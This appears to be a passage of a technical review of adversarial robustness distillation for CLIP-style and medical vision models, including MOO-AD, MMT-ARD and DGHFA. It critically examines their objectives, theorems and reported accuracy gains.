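Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, studied how well distilled models label every pixel of images from unseen domains. Their teacher was DINOv2, which has no text encoder. They trained a ViT-B student on images from a video game and tested it on real street scenes. The student scored 44.2% without a teacher and 49.9% with plain distillation, while the teacher scored 61.1%. They blame a conflict between the two objectives, since training on the labels steers the student towards features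 specific to the game, while matching the teacher steers it towards general ones. Their method therefore trains the student to match the teacher's features first, freezes them, and then trains on the labels. For students without foundation-model pretraining, they report an average gain of 10.6% over earlier distillation methods.

Recent work on unseen classes often starts with a CLIP model as the student. In *The Professor*, Algadhi, Alzuhair and colleagues (2026) distilled two ViT-L/14-sized teachers into a CLIP ViT-B/16 and measured the harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen classes. Using two teachers instead of one raised this mean by 0.16 points on Caltech-101 (everyday objects), 0.62 on UCF101 (actions) and 5.78 on EuroSAT (satellite images).

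Scores on such tests depend heavily on the model's original pretraining. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP scored 74.3% on unseen classes from 11 datasets with no adaptation to those classes, while PE-Core-L, a newer and larger model, scored 88.9%. A student that starts from CLIP therefore has most of its accuracy on "unseen" classes before distillation begins, whereas the ResNet-18 of Li and colleagues had to get all of it from the teacher.

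## From a robust large CLIP to a smaller CLIP

A small CLIP might close part of the 12-point robustness gap between FARE's ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32 by learning from a large robust CLIP during its own adversarial training. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, using multi-objective optimization-based adversarial distillation (MOO-AD).

Dong and colleagues use a CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned with TeCoA as the teacher, and the CLIP versions of ViT-B/32, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as students. Distillation runs for ten epochs on ImageNet and changes only the student's image encoder. Because the student keeps its text encoder, it remains a general CLIP model, so they test it on 14 other datasets as well as ImageNet. The ViT-B/32 image encoder needs about one-eighteenth of the teacher's arithmetic per image because it is smaller and processes fewer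 patches.

The teacher's scores are surprisingly high. It averages 71.0% on clean images over the 15 datasets and 54.2% under a 20-step PGD attack at 2/255. The best TeCoA ViT-L/14 of Schlarmann and colleagues averaged 43.6% at that radius, though on a different set of datasets and under a stronger attack. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, reports only 42.9% for a TeCoA ViT-L on the same 15 datasets, under PGD at half the radius. Different training settings might explain the discrepancy, which doesn't affect the students' scores but makes the gap between student and teacher uncertain.

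### Untargeted and targeted examples

The PGD attack described so far is untargeted. It raises the loss on the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack picks one wrong class $y_t$ in advance and lowers the loss on that class instead:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{k} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y_t,\, S(x+\delta^{k})\big)\Big)$$

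If the student most easily mistakes a photograph of a dog for a wolf, untargeted attacks on it will mostly end in "wolf", however often they are repeated. Targeted attacks can push the same photograph towards "cat", "horse" or "sofa", and the teacher's outputs along the way show the student more of how the teacher separates its classes. However, many of these attacks are weak, because the chosen class may be too far away to reach within the perturbation radius.

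Dong and colleagues distilled the same teacher into ViT-B/32 with each kind of example. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet and on three datasets the student did not train on (SUN397, Flower102 and CIFAR-100). The PGD attack is at 2/255. The two rows without a teacher come from the paper's results for each dataset.

| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD | Three unseen sets, clean | Three unseen sets, PGD |
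|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no teacher | 54.4 | 27.0 | 41.5 | 19.4 |
| FARE, no teacher | 50.9 | 24.6 | 53.2 | 22.2 |
| Distillation, untargeted examples | 53.4 | 29.1 | 51.1 | 16.9 |
| Distillation, targeted examples | 50.9 | 25.9 | 53.3 | 20.6 |
| MOO-AD | 59.3 | 36.6 | 55.7 | 24.7 |

Untargeted examples gave about three points more robustness than targeted ones on ImageNet, but nearly four points less on the unseen datasets. Dong and colleagues conclude that untargeted examples make the student overfit to the weakest points of the training classes, while targeted ones cover more of the teacher's behaviour.

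Ordinary distillation looks worse than the paper suggests when compared with the models trained without a teacher. On the unseen datasets, a student that learned from a large robust teacher on untargeted examples was less robust than one trained with TeCoA and no teacher. FARE, also without a teacher, beat both the untargeted and the targeted versions of distillation on these datasets.

These three datasets may exaggerate the problem, though. Over all 15 datasets, distillation on untargeted examples averaged 32.4% accuracy under PGD, or 33.0% with an extra loss term, while the full method averaged 35.7%. If these averages come from the same runs as the table, untargeted examples lowered accuracy by only one or two points on the other 11 datasets, compared with nearly eight points on these three. The paper gives no 15-dataset average for targeted examples alone, so the evidence for the trade-off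 comes only from ImageNet and three other datasets.

### How MOO-AD varies its attacks

MOO-AD tries to get examples that are both strong and varied. For each training image, it makes ten adversarial examples and steers each of them towards a different kind of mistake. It does so with two objectives, both to be minimised. If the $C$ classes carry the numbers 1 to $C$, and $S(x')_c$ is the student's probability for class $c$, then

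$$F_1(x') = \sum_{c=1}^{C} c\, S(x')_c, \qquad F_2(x') = C - F_1(x')$$

$F_1$ is the expected class number. An image that the student confidently places in class 7 has $F_1 = 7$. To make sure that the examples also cause errors, the method subtracts the cross-entropy losses of both models from each objective:

$$F_j'(x') = F_j(x') - \gamma_1\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x')\big) - \gamma_2\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, T(x')\big)$$

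A pair of weights $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ then merges the two into a single quantity to minimise:

$$L_w(x') = \max\big\{w_1 F_1'(x'),\; w_2 F_2'(x')\big\} + 0.001\,\big(w_1 F_1'(x') + w_2 F_2'(x')\big)$$

Each of the ten examples gets its own pair of weights. The attack takes ten PGD-style steps within 2/255, and a penalty pushes apart examples whose objective values are nearly equal.

The weights set the expected class number that the attack targets. If we ignore the cross-entropy terms and the small last term, the maximum is lowest where its two entries are equal, so $w_1 F_1 = w_2 (C - F_1)$, which gives $F_1 = w_2 C$. With ten classes and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the target is 3. Ten evenly spread pairs of weights therefore give ten evenly spread targets.

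### Problems with the objectives

Class numbers are arbitrary labels, so averaging them has no clear meaning. If cat is 1, dog is 2 and horse is 3, then $F_1 = 2$ both for an image that the student classifies as a dog with certainty and for one to which it assigns probability 0.5 each for cat and horse. If the numbers of dog and horse were swapped, the values would become 3 and 1.5, and the attack would search for different examples even though the images and models were the same. ImageNet's standard list starts with animals and continues mostly with objects, so its numbers carry some meaning, but another dataset's list might be alphabetical.

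The two objectives also always sum to $C$. In multi-objective optimization, a solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution improves one objective without worsening another. Here any gain in $F_1$ is an equal loss in $F_2$, so every possible image is Pareto-optimal before the cross-entropy terms are added. The search for a "diverse Pareto front" therefore only tries different values along a single scale.

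Dong and colleagues offer a theorem to link variety in the objectives to variety in the images. If $F_1$ cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the image, and the objective values of two solutions differ by at least $d$, then the images differ by at least

$$\|x_a - x_b\| \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\, d}{2L}$$

This is correct but weak. It shows only that a continuous model needs different inputs to give different outputs, and the proof never uses the solutions' Pareto optimality. If small perturbations can fool the network, $L$ is large and the guaranteed distance is tiny.

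With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1$, the class numbers should largely determine the direction of each step, because $F_1$ ranges from 1 to 1,000 on ImageNet, whereas a probability of 0.1% for the correct class gives a cross-entropy of just 6.9. In line with this, raising both $\gamma$ values from 0.5 to 2 made little difference. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.2% to 36.1% on ImageNet and fell from 24.4% to 23.7% on the three unseen datasets. Dong and colleagues chose their settings on a tenth of CIFAR-10, where $F_1$ only goes up to 10, and used them unchanged on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is also one of the 14 supposedly unseen test sets.

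It is also unclear which attack Dong and colleagues ran, because their pseudocode differs from their formulas. The pseudocode multiplies the student's probabilities by the image's label instead of by the class numbers, reverses the sign of the student's cross-entropy, and limits the size of each step but not of the total perturbation.

The examples may still work for a simpler reason than the one in the theory. Ten attacks aimed at different parts of the class list will probably cause more kinds of mistakes than one attack, however the numbers are interpreted.

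### Matching the teacher one by one and as a group

Once it has the ten examples $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$, MOO-AD trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities on the clean image and on each attacked version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MOPA}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x'_i)\,\|\,S(x'_i)\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ is 4, and a larger value makes the student more robust but less accurate on clean images. The loss compares probabilities over ImageNet's classes rather than image vectors, so the teacher's and student's vectors can have different lengths. But the student then learns about the teacher's image space only through those 1,000 classes.

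This is the perturbed target $T(x')$, which Maroto and colleagues also favour. Dong and colleagues argue that giving both models the same input avoids forcing the student to be smoother than its teacher. But their attack raises the teacher's loss as well as the student's, so some examples will fool the teacher, and the student will learn to copy its mistakes. MOO-AD doesn't correct these targets by mixing in the hard label, as Maroto and colleagues do, or discard the images, as DAD does.

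A further term compares the ten teacher outputs with the ten student outputs as groups:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[k(z, z')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(w, w')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(z, w)\big]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are teacher outputs, $w$ and $w'$ are student outputs, and $k$ is a kernel, a function that is large when two vectors are similar. This quantity is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. It does not depend on which output belongs to which image. If the teacher gives outputs $a$ and $b$ for two attacked images and the student gives $b$ and $a$, the group term is zero even though the student fails to match the teacher on either image. The group term can therefore only supplement the matching loss, and the total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MOPA}} + 2.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDM}}$. Neither term includes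 the correct label, which is used only to generate the attack.

### What the robust-risk theorem proves

Dong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train on their examples. They split a model's robust risk, the share of images on which an attack within the radius can produce an error, into two parts. The natural risk $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share that the model gets wrong without any attack, and the boundary risk $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right until someone attacks. Let $D$ be the original data, $M$ the added adversarial examples, and $M^{\checkmark}$ the ones among them that the student classifies correctly. The theorem is that

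$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(D \cup M) \ge R_{\mathrm{rob}}(D) \quad \text{if} \quad \kappa = R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(M^{\checkmark}) - R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(D) \ge R_{\mathrm{nat}}(D)$$

The proof splits the added examples by whether the student already gets them wrong. Those it gets wrong have a robust risk of 1, which is at least as high as the risk on $D$. The rest have no natural risk, so their robust risk is $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(D) + \kappa$. By the condition, this is at least as high as $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(D) + R_{\mathrm{nat}}(D)$, the robust risk on $D$. Adding either kind of example therefore cannot lower the average robust risk.

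If training brings the risk on the enlarged dataset down to 50%, the risk on the original images is at most 50%. But the same is true of any sufficiently hard set of extra examples, and harder examples make the bound looser. The main paper describes the risk on the enlarged dataset as "strictly tighter", although the appendix proves that it is higher. The theorem also does not involve the teacher or unseen datasets, and it concerns errors against the true labels, which the distillation loss does not use. So it gives no reason to expect better zero-shot robustness, the method's purpose.

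The condition also does not always hold. Dong and colleagues write that it holds throughout training, but in the sixth epoch, the earliest they list, $\kappa$ is 0.391 and the natural risk is 0.413. By the tenth epoch, $\kappa$ is 0.286 and the natural risk is 0.262. These measurements presumably come from training images, because a natural risk of 0.262 means 73.8% accuracy, while the finished student scores 59.3% on ImageNet's test images.

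### Results on 15 datasets

The table gives average accuracies over all 15 datasets for ViT-B/32, in percent. The last three columns are for AutoAttack at increasing radii.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |
| TeCoA | 48.8 | 27.3 | 25.8 | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 49.7 | 28.4 | 27.0 | 18.2 | 11.2 |
| FARE | 56.7 | 30.9 | 29.3 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
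| MOO-AD | 59.0 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 24.3 | 16.6 |
| Teacher (ViT-L/14) | 71.0 | 54.2 | – | – | – |

MOO-AD leads FARE by 4.9 points under AutoAttack at 2/255 and by 5.1 points at 4/255, and is also more accurate on clean images. At 4/255, its accuracy is nearly 50% higher than FARE's, though both scores are low. Its PGD and AutoAttack scores differ by less than two points, so its robustness does not appear to be an artefact of a weak attack. The student is still 18.5 points behind the teacher under PGD, and distillation closes only about a fifth of the gap between FARE and the teacher.

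The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

| Dataset (PGD, 2/255) | FARE | MOO-AD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 23.4 | 45.3 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet | 24.6 | 36.6 | 52.2 |
| Oxford Pets | 46.3 | 55.4 | 79.3 |
| Food101 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 49.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.7 | 10.1 | 38.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 19.5 | 20.0 | 42.8 |

PCAM alone accounts for 31% of the average gain over FARE. The teacher scores 51.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.3% under attack, about what a model would get on this two-class dataset by always giving the same answer. The student seems to have copied a nearly constant answer, which is hard to attack but useless. On the 13 datasets other than PCAM and ImageNet, the average gain over FARE is 2.9 points.

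Much of the remaining gain comes from datasets whose classes overlap with ImageNet's. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog and several of cat, and the student gains nine points on pets. On cars and textures, it gains less than half a point, even though the teacher is more than 20 points better. This fits a loss that transfers what the teacher has learned only through its probabilities for ImageNet's classes. A robust teacher may be able to tell car models apart under attack, but its probabilities for photographs of sofas and terriers would carry little of that information.

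A larger training radius can produce similar robustness without a teacher. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE ViT-B/32, trained at 4/255, came within a point of MOO-AD at 2/255 but was about ten points less accurate on clean images. MOO-AD's advantage may therefore lie more in keeping clean accuracy than in robustness. The datasets differ too much for a closer comparison.

### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

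TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE all fine-tune the small model without a large teacher. The main comparison in Dong and colleagues is therefore between having such a teacher and not having one, and it includes none of the earlier adversarial distillation methods, such as ARD, RSLAD or AdaAD. Their ablations allow a rough separation of the effects. These are average accuracies under AutoAttack at 2/255, again for ViT-B/32 on 15 datasets:

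| Training | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| TeCoA, no teacher | 25.8 |
| FARE, no teacher | 29.3 |
| Distillation on untargeted examples | 31.1 |
| The same, with the group term | 31.4 |
| Distillation on MOO-AD's examples | 33.3 |
| The same, with the group term (full method) | 34.2 |

Plain adversarial distillation beats TeCoA by 5.3 points but FARE by only 1.8. The varied examples add another 2.2 points. The group term adds 0.9 points with those examples and 0.4 with untargeted ones. So well over half of MOO-AD's lead over FARE comes from its choice of examples and the group term, rather than from simply having a large teacher.

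The number of examples per image matters as much as their kind:

| Examples per image | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 30.9 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 58.2 | 32.7 | 78.2 |
| 10 | 59.0 | 34.2 | 98.9 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 34.4 | 140.7 |
| 30 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 181.5 |

With a single MOO-AD example per image, the student is no more robust than with ordinary untargeted examples. The benefit appears only with several examples per image, so it may come from the number of attacks rather than from MOO-AD's elaborate objectives. Ten untargeted attacks from different random starts, or ten attacks on randomly chosen target classes, might also help. Dong and colleagues do not report such a test with the number of examples held equal, so we cannot tell whether the objectives are necessary.

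Adding other kinds of examples made the student less robust. Dong and colleagues report 32.1% under AutoAttack with untargeted examples added, 32.8% with targeted ones and 33.4% with both. They suggest that the additions disturb the variety of the set. If so, it is odd that adding both kinds reduced robustness less than adding either alone.

Training with ten examples takes 1.8 times as long as with one, or about 16.5 hours for the full ten epochs. Each extra example adds only about four minutes per epoch, which is surprisingly little given that it needs ten gradient steps through both the large teacher and the student. Using 30 examples nearly doubles the training time again and gains only 0.3 points. The finished student runs at the same speed as any other CLIP of its size, however many examples were used in training.

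### Smaller gains for ResNet students

The gains are smaller when the student is a convolutional network. PMG-AFT is the best baseline for both ResNets. The table gives averages over the same 15 datasets, with AutoAttack at 2/255.

| Student | Clean, PMG-AFT | Clean, MOO-AD | AutoAttack, PMG-AFT | AutoAttack, MOO-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 46.3 | 49.8 | 26.3 | 28.3 |

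A lead of 1.5 points for ResNet-50 is small for a method that adds a large teacher and ten attacks per image. Dong and colleagues give single figures without a spread over repeated runs, so part of the lead could be chance. They also ran no ablations on the ResNets, so it is unclear whether plain distillation would have done as well on them.

The smaller gain could be due to the students' limited capacity or to the difficulty of copying a vision transformer with a convolutional network. The ResNet results can't distinguish between these explanations because the study included no small transformer students. Either way, ViT-B/32 benefited most, and it is large for a phone.

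### Comparisons with later work

No later paper seems to use MOO-AD as a baseline, even among papers that share an author with it. Li and colleagues' *MMT-ARD*, which also distils a robust ViT-L/14 into a ViT-B/32, compares its two-teacher method with distillation from one teacher and does not cite MOO-AD. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* cites MOO-AD but does not include it in its tables.

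That 2026 paper is still a useful comparison because its method has no large teacher. The method arranges the class names in a tree, with "fox" under "canine" and "canine" under "carnivore", and makes each attack work against several levels of the tree at once. Its ViT-B/32 reached 29.5% under AutoAttack at 2/255 on the same 15 datasets, compared with 34.2% for MOO-AD. But the setups differ, since the hierarchical method used a three-step attack in training and MOO-AD used a ten-step one, and their FARE baselines scored 27.2% and 29.3% respectively. Over those baselines, the hierarchical method gained 2.3 points and MOO-AD gained 4.9.

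The two papers are easier to compare on visual prompt tuning, a less compute-intensive form of training that freezes the image encoder and learns 100 extra input vectors. Here TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE each have the same scores in both papers, which suggests a shared setup. At 2/255, MOO-AD reached 18.8% under AutoAttack, the hierarchical method 17.5% and PMG-AFT 16.5%. With this training, MOO-AD's large teacher and ten varied examples gained it only 1.2 points over the hierarchical method, which has no teacher.

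The advantage disappears on BLIP, a vision-language model that writes captions. Both papers again list the same baseline scores. On attacked images, MOO-AD's captions scored 61.5 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 58.7 for FARE and 62.5 for the hierarchical method. MOO-AD found the right text for an attacked image 58.2% of the time, and the hierarchical method did so 57.9% of the time.

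Research on which examples to distil on is continuing, mostly outside CLIP. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) pairs each attack on the student with a second example designed to suit the teacher, and trains the student's output on the attacked image to match the teacher's outputs on both. This could reduce the risk that the student copies a fooled teacher, which MOO-AD does not remove. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method improved accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.72 points over earlier distillation methods.

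## A two-teacher trial and medical images

MOO-AD's student learned from a single robust teacher, and adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers such a teacher's accuracy on clean images. *MMT-ARD* (Li and colleagues, November 2025) adds a second teacher that was not adversarially fine-tuned. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 teaches the student on clean images, and a ViT-L/14 fine-tuned with PMG-AFT teaches it on attacked ones. The students are CLIP's ViT-B/32, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and the main dataset is ImageNet.

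With $x'$ as the image attacked to fool the student, the loss amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\mathrm{clean}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\mathrm{clean}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + w_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\mathrm{adv}}(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

(This follows the paper's description in words. The printed formula puts maximum distances, which are single numbers, where the KL divergence needs probability vectors.)

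### How confidence sets the weights

A teacher's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. The weights depend on the ratio $\rho$ of the two confidences:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{conf}_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\mathrm{conf}_{\mathrm{clean}} + 10^{-5}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\rho - r_0)}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{clean}} = 1 - w_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The robust teacher gets more weight the more confident it is relative to the clean one. The two teachers get equal weight when $\rho = r_0$, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights change around that point.

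Suppose the clean teacher is 90% sure of its answer and the robust teacher is 60% sure, so $\rho \approx 0.67$. With $\lambda = 5$, the robust teacher's weight is 0.16 if $r_0 = 1$ and 0.70 if $r_0 = 0.5$. Li and colleagues give no values for either constant, so we can't tell from the formula which teacher the student mostly learned from.

A teacher's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its prediction is correct. If an attack makes the robust teacher classify a dog as a wolf with 90% confidence, that prediction gets as much weight as a correct one made with the same confidence.

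An experiment with fixed weights shows how much the balance matters. It uses a ViT-B/32 student, and its robust accuracies match the main results for PGD at 2/255.

| Weight of robust teacher ÷ weight of clean teacher | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 69.9 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 21.8 |
| 6 | 63.9 | 34.4 |
| 7 | 63.7 | 34.4 |
| 23 | 62.9 | 34.6 |
| Robust teacher only | 62.0 | 34.6 |
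| Confidence-based weights | 63.5 | 34.8 |

When the two teachers have equal weights, the student gains ten points of clean accuracy and loses two-thirds of its robustness. As the ratio of the robust teacher's weight to the clean teacher's rises, the student regains robustness slowly at first, then recovers more than half of the loss between ratios of four and six, an oddly sharp jump. Above six, the clean teacher adds up to two points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

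A fixed ratio of six gives 0.4 points more clean accuracy than the confidence formula and 0.4 points less robustness, so there is no sign here that adjusting the weights image by image helps. Li and colleagues' conclusion that fixed weights are inferior holds only for badly chosen ones.

Their theorem about multiple teachers doesn't explain the pattern either. Define a model's margin $\gamma$ on an image as its raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. Suppose the student's raw scores on the clean image are within $\Delta$ of the teachers' weighted average, and each score changes by at most $L$ times the Euclidean length of the perturbation. For perturbations no longer than $\varepsilon$, the student's margin on the attacked image is then at least

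$$\sum_m w_m \gamma_m(x) - 2\Delta - 2L\varepsilon$$

This is correct, but it uses the teachers' margins only on the clean image, so a teacher that the slightest attack would fool counts as much as a robust teacher with the same clean margin. The student's protection comes from a small $L$, and the theorem doesn't establish how either teacher would make $L$ small. The requirement on $L$ is also strict. Changing every pixel value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.5. With an average margin of 4 and $\Delta = 0.5$, the guarantee then requires $L$ to be below 1.

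### Claimed and tabulated gains

Li and colleagues claim a gain of 4.32 points in robust accuracy for ViT-B/32, from 45.02% to 49.34%. Their main table also lists 49.34%, but it lists the one-teacher baseline as 49.00%, so the gain is 0.34 points. The table below gives accuracy under PGD at each radius, first with one teacher and then with two.

| Student | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
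|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 61.8 → 63.5 | 49.0 → 49.3 | 34.6 → 34.8 | 22.7 → 22.2 | 13.8 → 12.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.9 → 46.6 | 23.9 → 25.4 | 10.1 → 10.9 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 45.8 → 49.5 | 20.4 → 27.3 | 7.5 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 4.8 | 0.6 → 1.6 |

At 4/255, the second teacher makes ViT-B/32 slightly less robust. The abstract's other two claims are also poorly supported. It claims a 3.5-point gain in zero-shot accuracy for ViT-B/32, but the largest gain in the table is 0.7 points. It also claims a 2.3-fold improvement in training efficiency, but the paper reports no training times or learning curves, and a second ViT-L/14 adds computation to each training step. There seems to be no later version of the paper that explains these differences.

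Even the 0.34-point gain may be noise. Every clean and robust accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 0.02 points, as would be expected from a test on 5,000 images. On a test of that size, the gain amounts to 17 images. Li and colleagues write that they averaged three runs, but such averages would hardly ever all be multiples of 0.02, so the results appear to come from single runs.

ResNet-101 gained far more, 6.9 points at 1/255. (The text gives only the 2.52-point gain at 3/255.) Part of the gain is probably due to a poor baseline. With one teacher, ResNet-101 was less robust than the smaller ResNet-50 at every radius, which suggests that its training had gone badly.

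The gains in clean accuracy are more convincing. All three students gained between 1.6 and 3.6 points, as did a fourth, a ViT-B/32 trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. A little supervision from a clean teacher therefore seems to recover some clean accuracy without much loss of robustness at small radii. The study has no student trained without a large robust teacher, so we don't know how much robustness that teacher provided. It also doesn't use AutoAttack.

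Researchers are also still developing two-teacher distillation for conventional models on smaller images. *CIARD*, a 2025 method, keeps retraining the robust teacher as the adversarial examples change. Its reported gains across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet average 3.53% in robustness and 5.87% in clean accuracy.

### Distilling medical models

Medical imaging has its own vision-language models, and hospitals may want smaller versions that are harder to fool. In *DGHFA*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) distilled two such models, CONCH and CXR-CLIP, into a ResNet-18. CONCH is a ViT-B/16 for microscope images of tissue, and CXR-CLIP is for chest X-rays. Neither teacher had been trained adversarially.

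The student keeps the teacher's text encoder, though a diagnostic model with a fixed list of classes doesn't need it after training. CONCH's image encoder is about eight times the size of the student, while the X-ray teacher is much closer in size. The published paper calls the X-ray teacher a ViT-Tiny, which would have about half as many parameters as the student, but Xiao and colleagues corrected this to Swin-Tiny in their reply to reviewers. The Swin-Tiny model, one of the versions described in *CXR-CLIP* (2023), has about 28 million parameters, compared with the student's 11 million.

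The loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x')\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{grad}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}}$$

The first three are ordinary training, adversarial training and ordinary distillation on clean images. Ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 finds $x'$ by increasing the student's cross-entropy. The teacher never processes attacked images.

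The fourth term, gradient calibration, trains the student to match the gradient of the teacher's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{grad}} = \big(\alpha(x) + \phi\, u_c\big)\, \big\|\nabla \mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x)\big) - \nabla \mathrm{CE}\big(y, T(x)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

The printed formula takes these gradients with respect to the encoders' weights, which can't be right because the two encoders have different numbers of weights, so their gradients can't be subtracted. Xiao and colleagues presumably mean gradients with respect to the image's pixels, which have the same shape for both models and show which pixels most affect the loss. They reason that robust models tend to have gradients that follow visible edges and textures, and that a pretrained medical model's gradients do too.

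But it is unclear why copying the gradients of a non-robust teacher should make a student robust. To a first approximation, an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can add at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values to the loss. A student that copied the teacher's gradient exactly would, to that approximation, be just as easy to attack. The term may still help by steering the student towards useful parts of the image.

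The weight $\alpha(x)$ is one minus the teacher's confidence, so the gradient term counts more on images where the teacher is less confident. MMT-ARD does the reverse, giving a teacher less weight when it is uncertain. The class weight $u_c$ is meant to rise for classes that are easy to attack. However, the printed update subtracts the excess loss, so with a step of 0.1, the most vulnerable class can lose up to 0.1 of its weight at each update. A reviewer asked about this formula, and the reply restated the intended effect without addressing the minus sign.

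The last term, feature alignment, compares the student's vector for the clean image with its vectors for several attacked versions $x'_s$ of increasing strength $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}} = \sum_s v_s \big\|s_{\mathrm{img}}(x) - s_{\mathrm{img}}(x'_s)\big\|_2^2, \qquad v_s \propto \exp\big(2\,s\,t/t_{\max}\big)$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{img}}$ is the student's image encoder and $t$ is the current epoch out of $t_{\max}$. With three strengths numbered 1 to 3, the weights start at a third each and end at about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, so training gradually concentrates on the strongest attack. This term does not use the teacher and resembles TRADES applied to image vectors. On the tissue images, the benefit levels off at about six attacked versions per image.

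### Results on tissue images and X-rays

Xiao and colleagues trained and tested the tissue model on CRC100K, which has 100,000 image patches in nine classes, and the X-ray model on RSNA, which has 26,684 chest X-rays in two classes. The table gives percent accuracy, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Model | CRC100K, clean | CRC100K, AutoAttack | RSNA, clean | RSNA, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.7 | 44.5 | 78.2 | 29.5 |
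| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 75.8 | 62.7 | 70.2 | 46.7 |
| TRADES | 87.5 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 60.5 |
| RSLAD | 90.5 | 83.7 | 81.3 | 63.6 |
| AdaAD | 93.2 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 66.9 |
| DGHFA | 95.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 68.4 |
| Teacher, zero-shot | 79.8 | 50.6 | 80.2 | 40.3 |
| Teacher, fine-tuned | 97.3 | 63.6 | 89.5 | 54.5 |

The abstract reports gains of 2.3 points on tissue and 1.7 on X-rays, which match DGHFA's average lead over AdaAD across four attacks. Under AutoAttack alone, the leads are 1.8 and 1.5 points. Xiao and colleagues also told reviewers that a newer distillation method from 2024 reached 85.5% on CRC100K. They promised to add this result to the table, but the published version omits it. DGHFA leads that method by 0.8 points on tissue.

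The robust accuracies are probably all too high because the attacks were too weak. Undefended CLIP models fall to zero accuracy under strong attacks at a quarter of this radius, yet the undefended ResNet-18 keeps 44.5% accuracy on tissue. The fine-tuned teacher, also undefended, even beats the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on both datasets.

The adversarial training baseline also looks weak. *Validation of expert system enhanced deep learning algorithm for automated screening*, a study of pneumonia detection, counts 6,012 images with lung opacity among RSNA's 26,684. If the two classes are images with and without opacity, a model that always predicts "no opacity" is right 77.5% of the time, and no attack can change its prediction. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores only 70.2% on clean images. DGHFA's student scores eight points above the constant prediction on clean images but nine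 points below it under AutoAttack. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many cases of pneumonia the student would miss, and Xiao and colleagues report no other measure.

The baseline is so weak that the teacher's benefit is hard to judge. RSLAD with a non-robust medical teacher beats adversarial training by 21 points on tissue. Zi and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where RSLAD scored three points below adversarial training when its soft labels came from a non-robust teacher. TRADES normally has no teacher. If Xiao and colleagues ran it that way, the teacher and all of DGHFA's extra terms together add 6.8 points on tissue. However, they list TRADES among the distillation methods without explaining how it uses a teacher.

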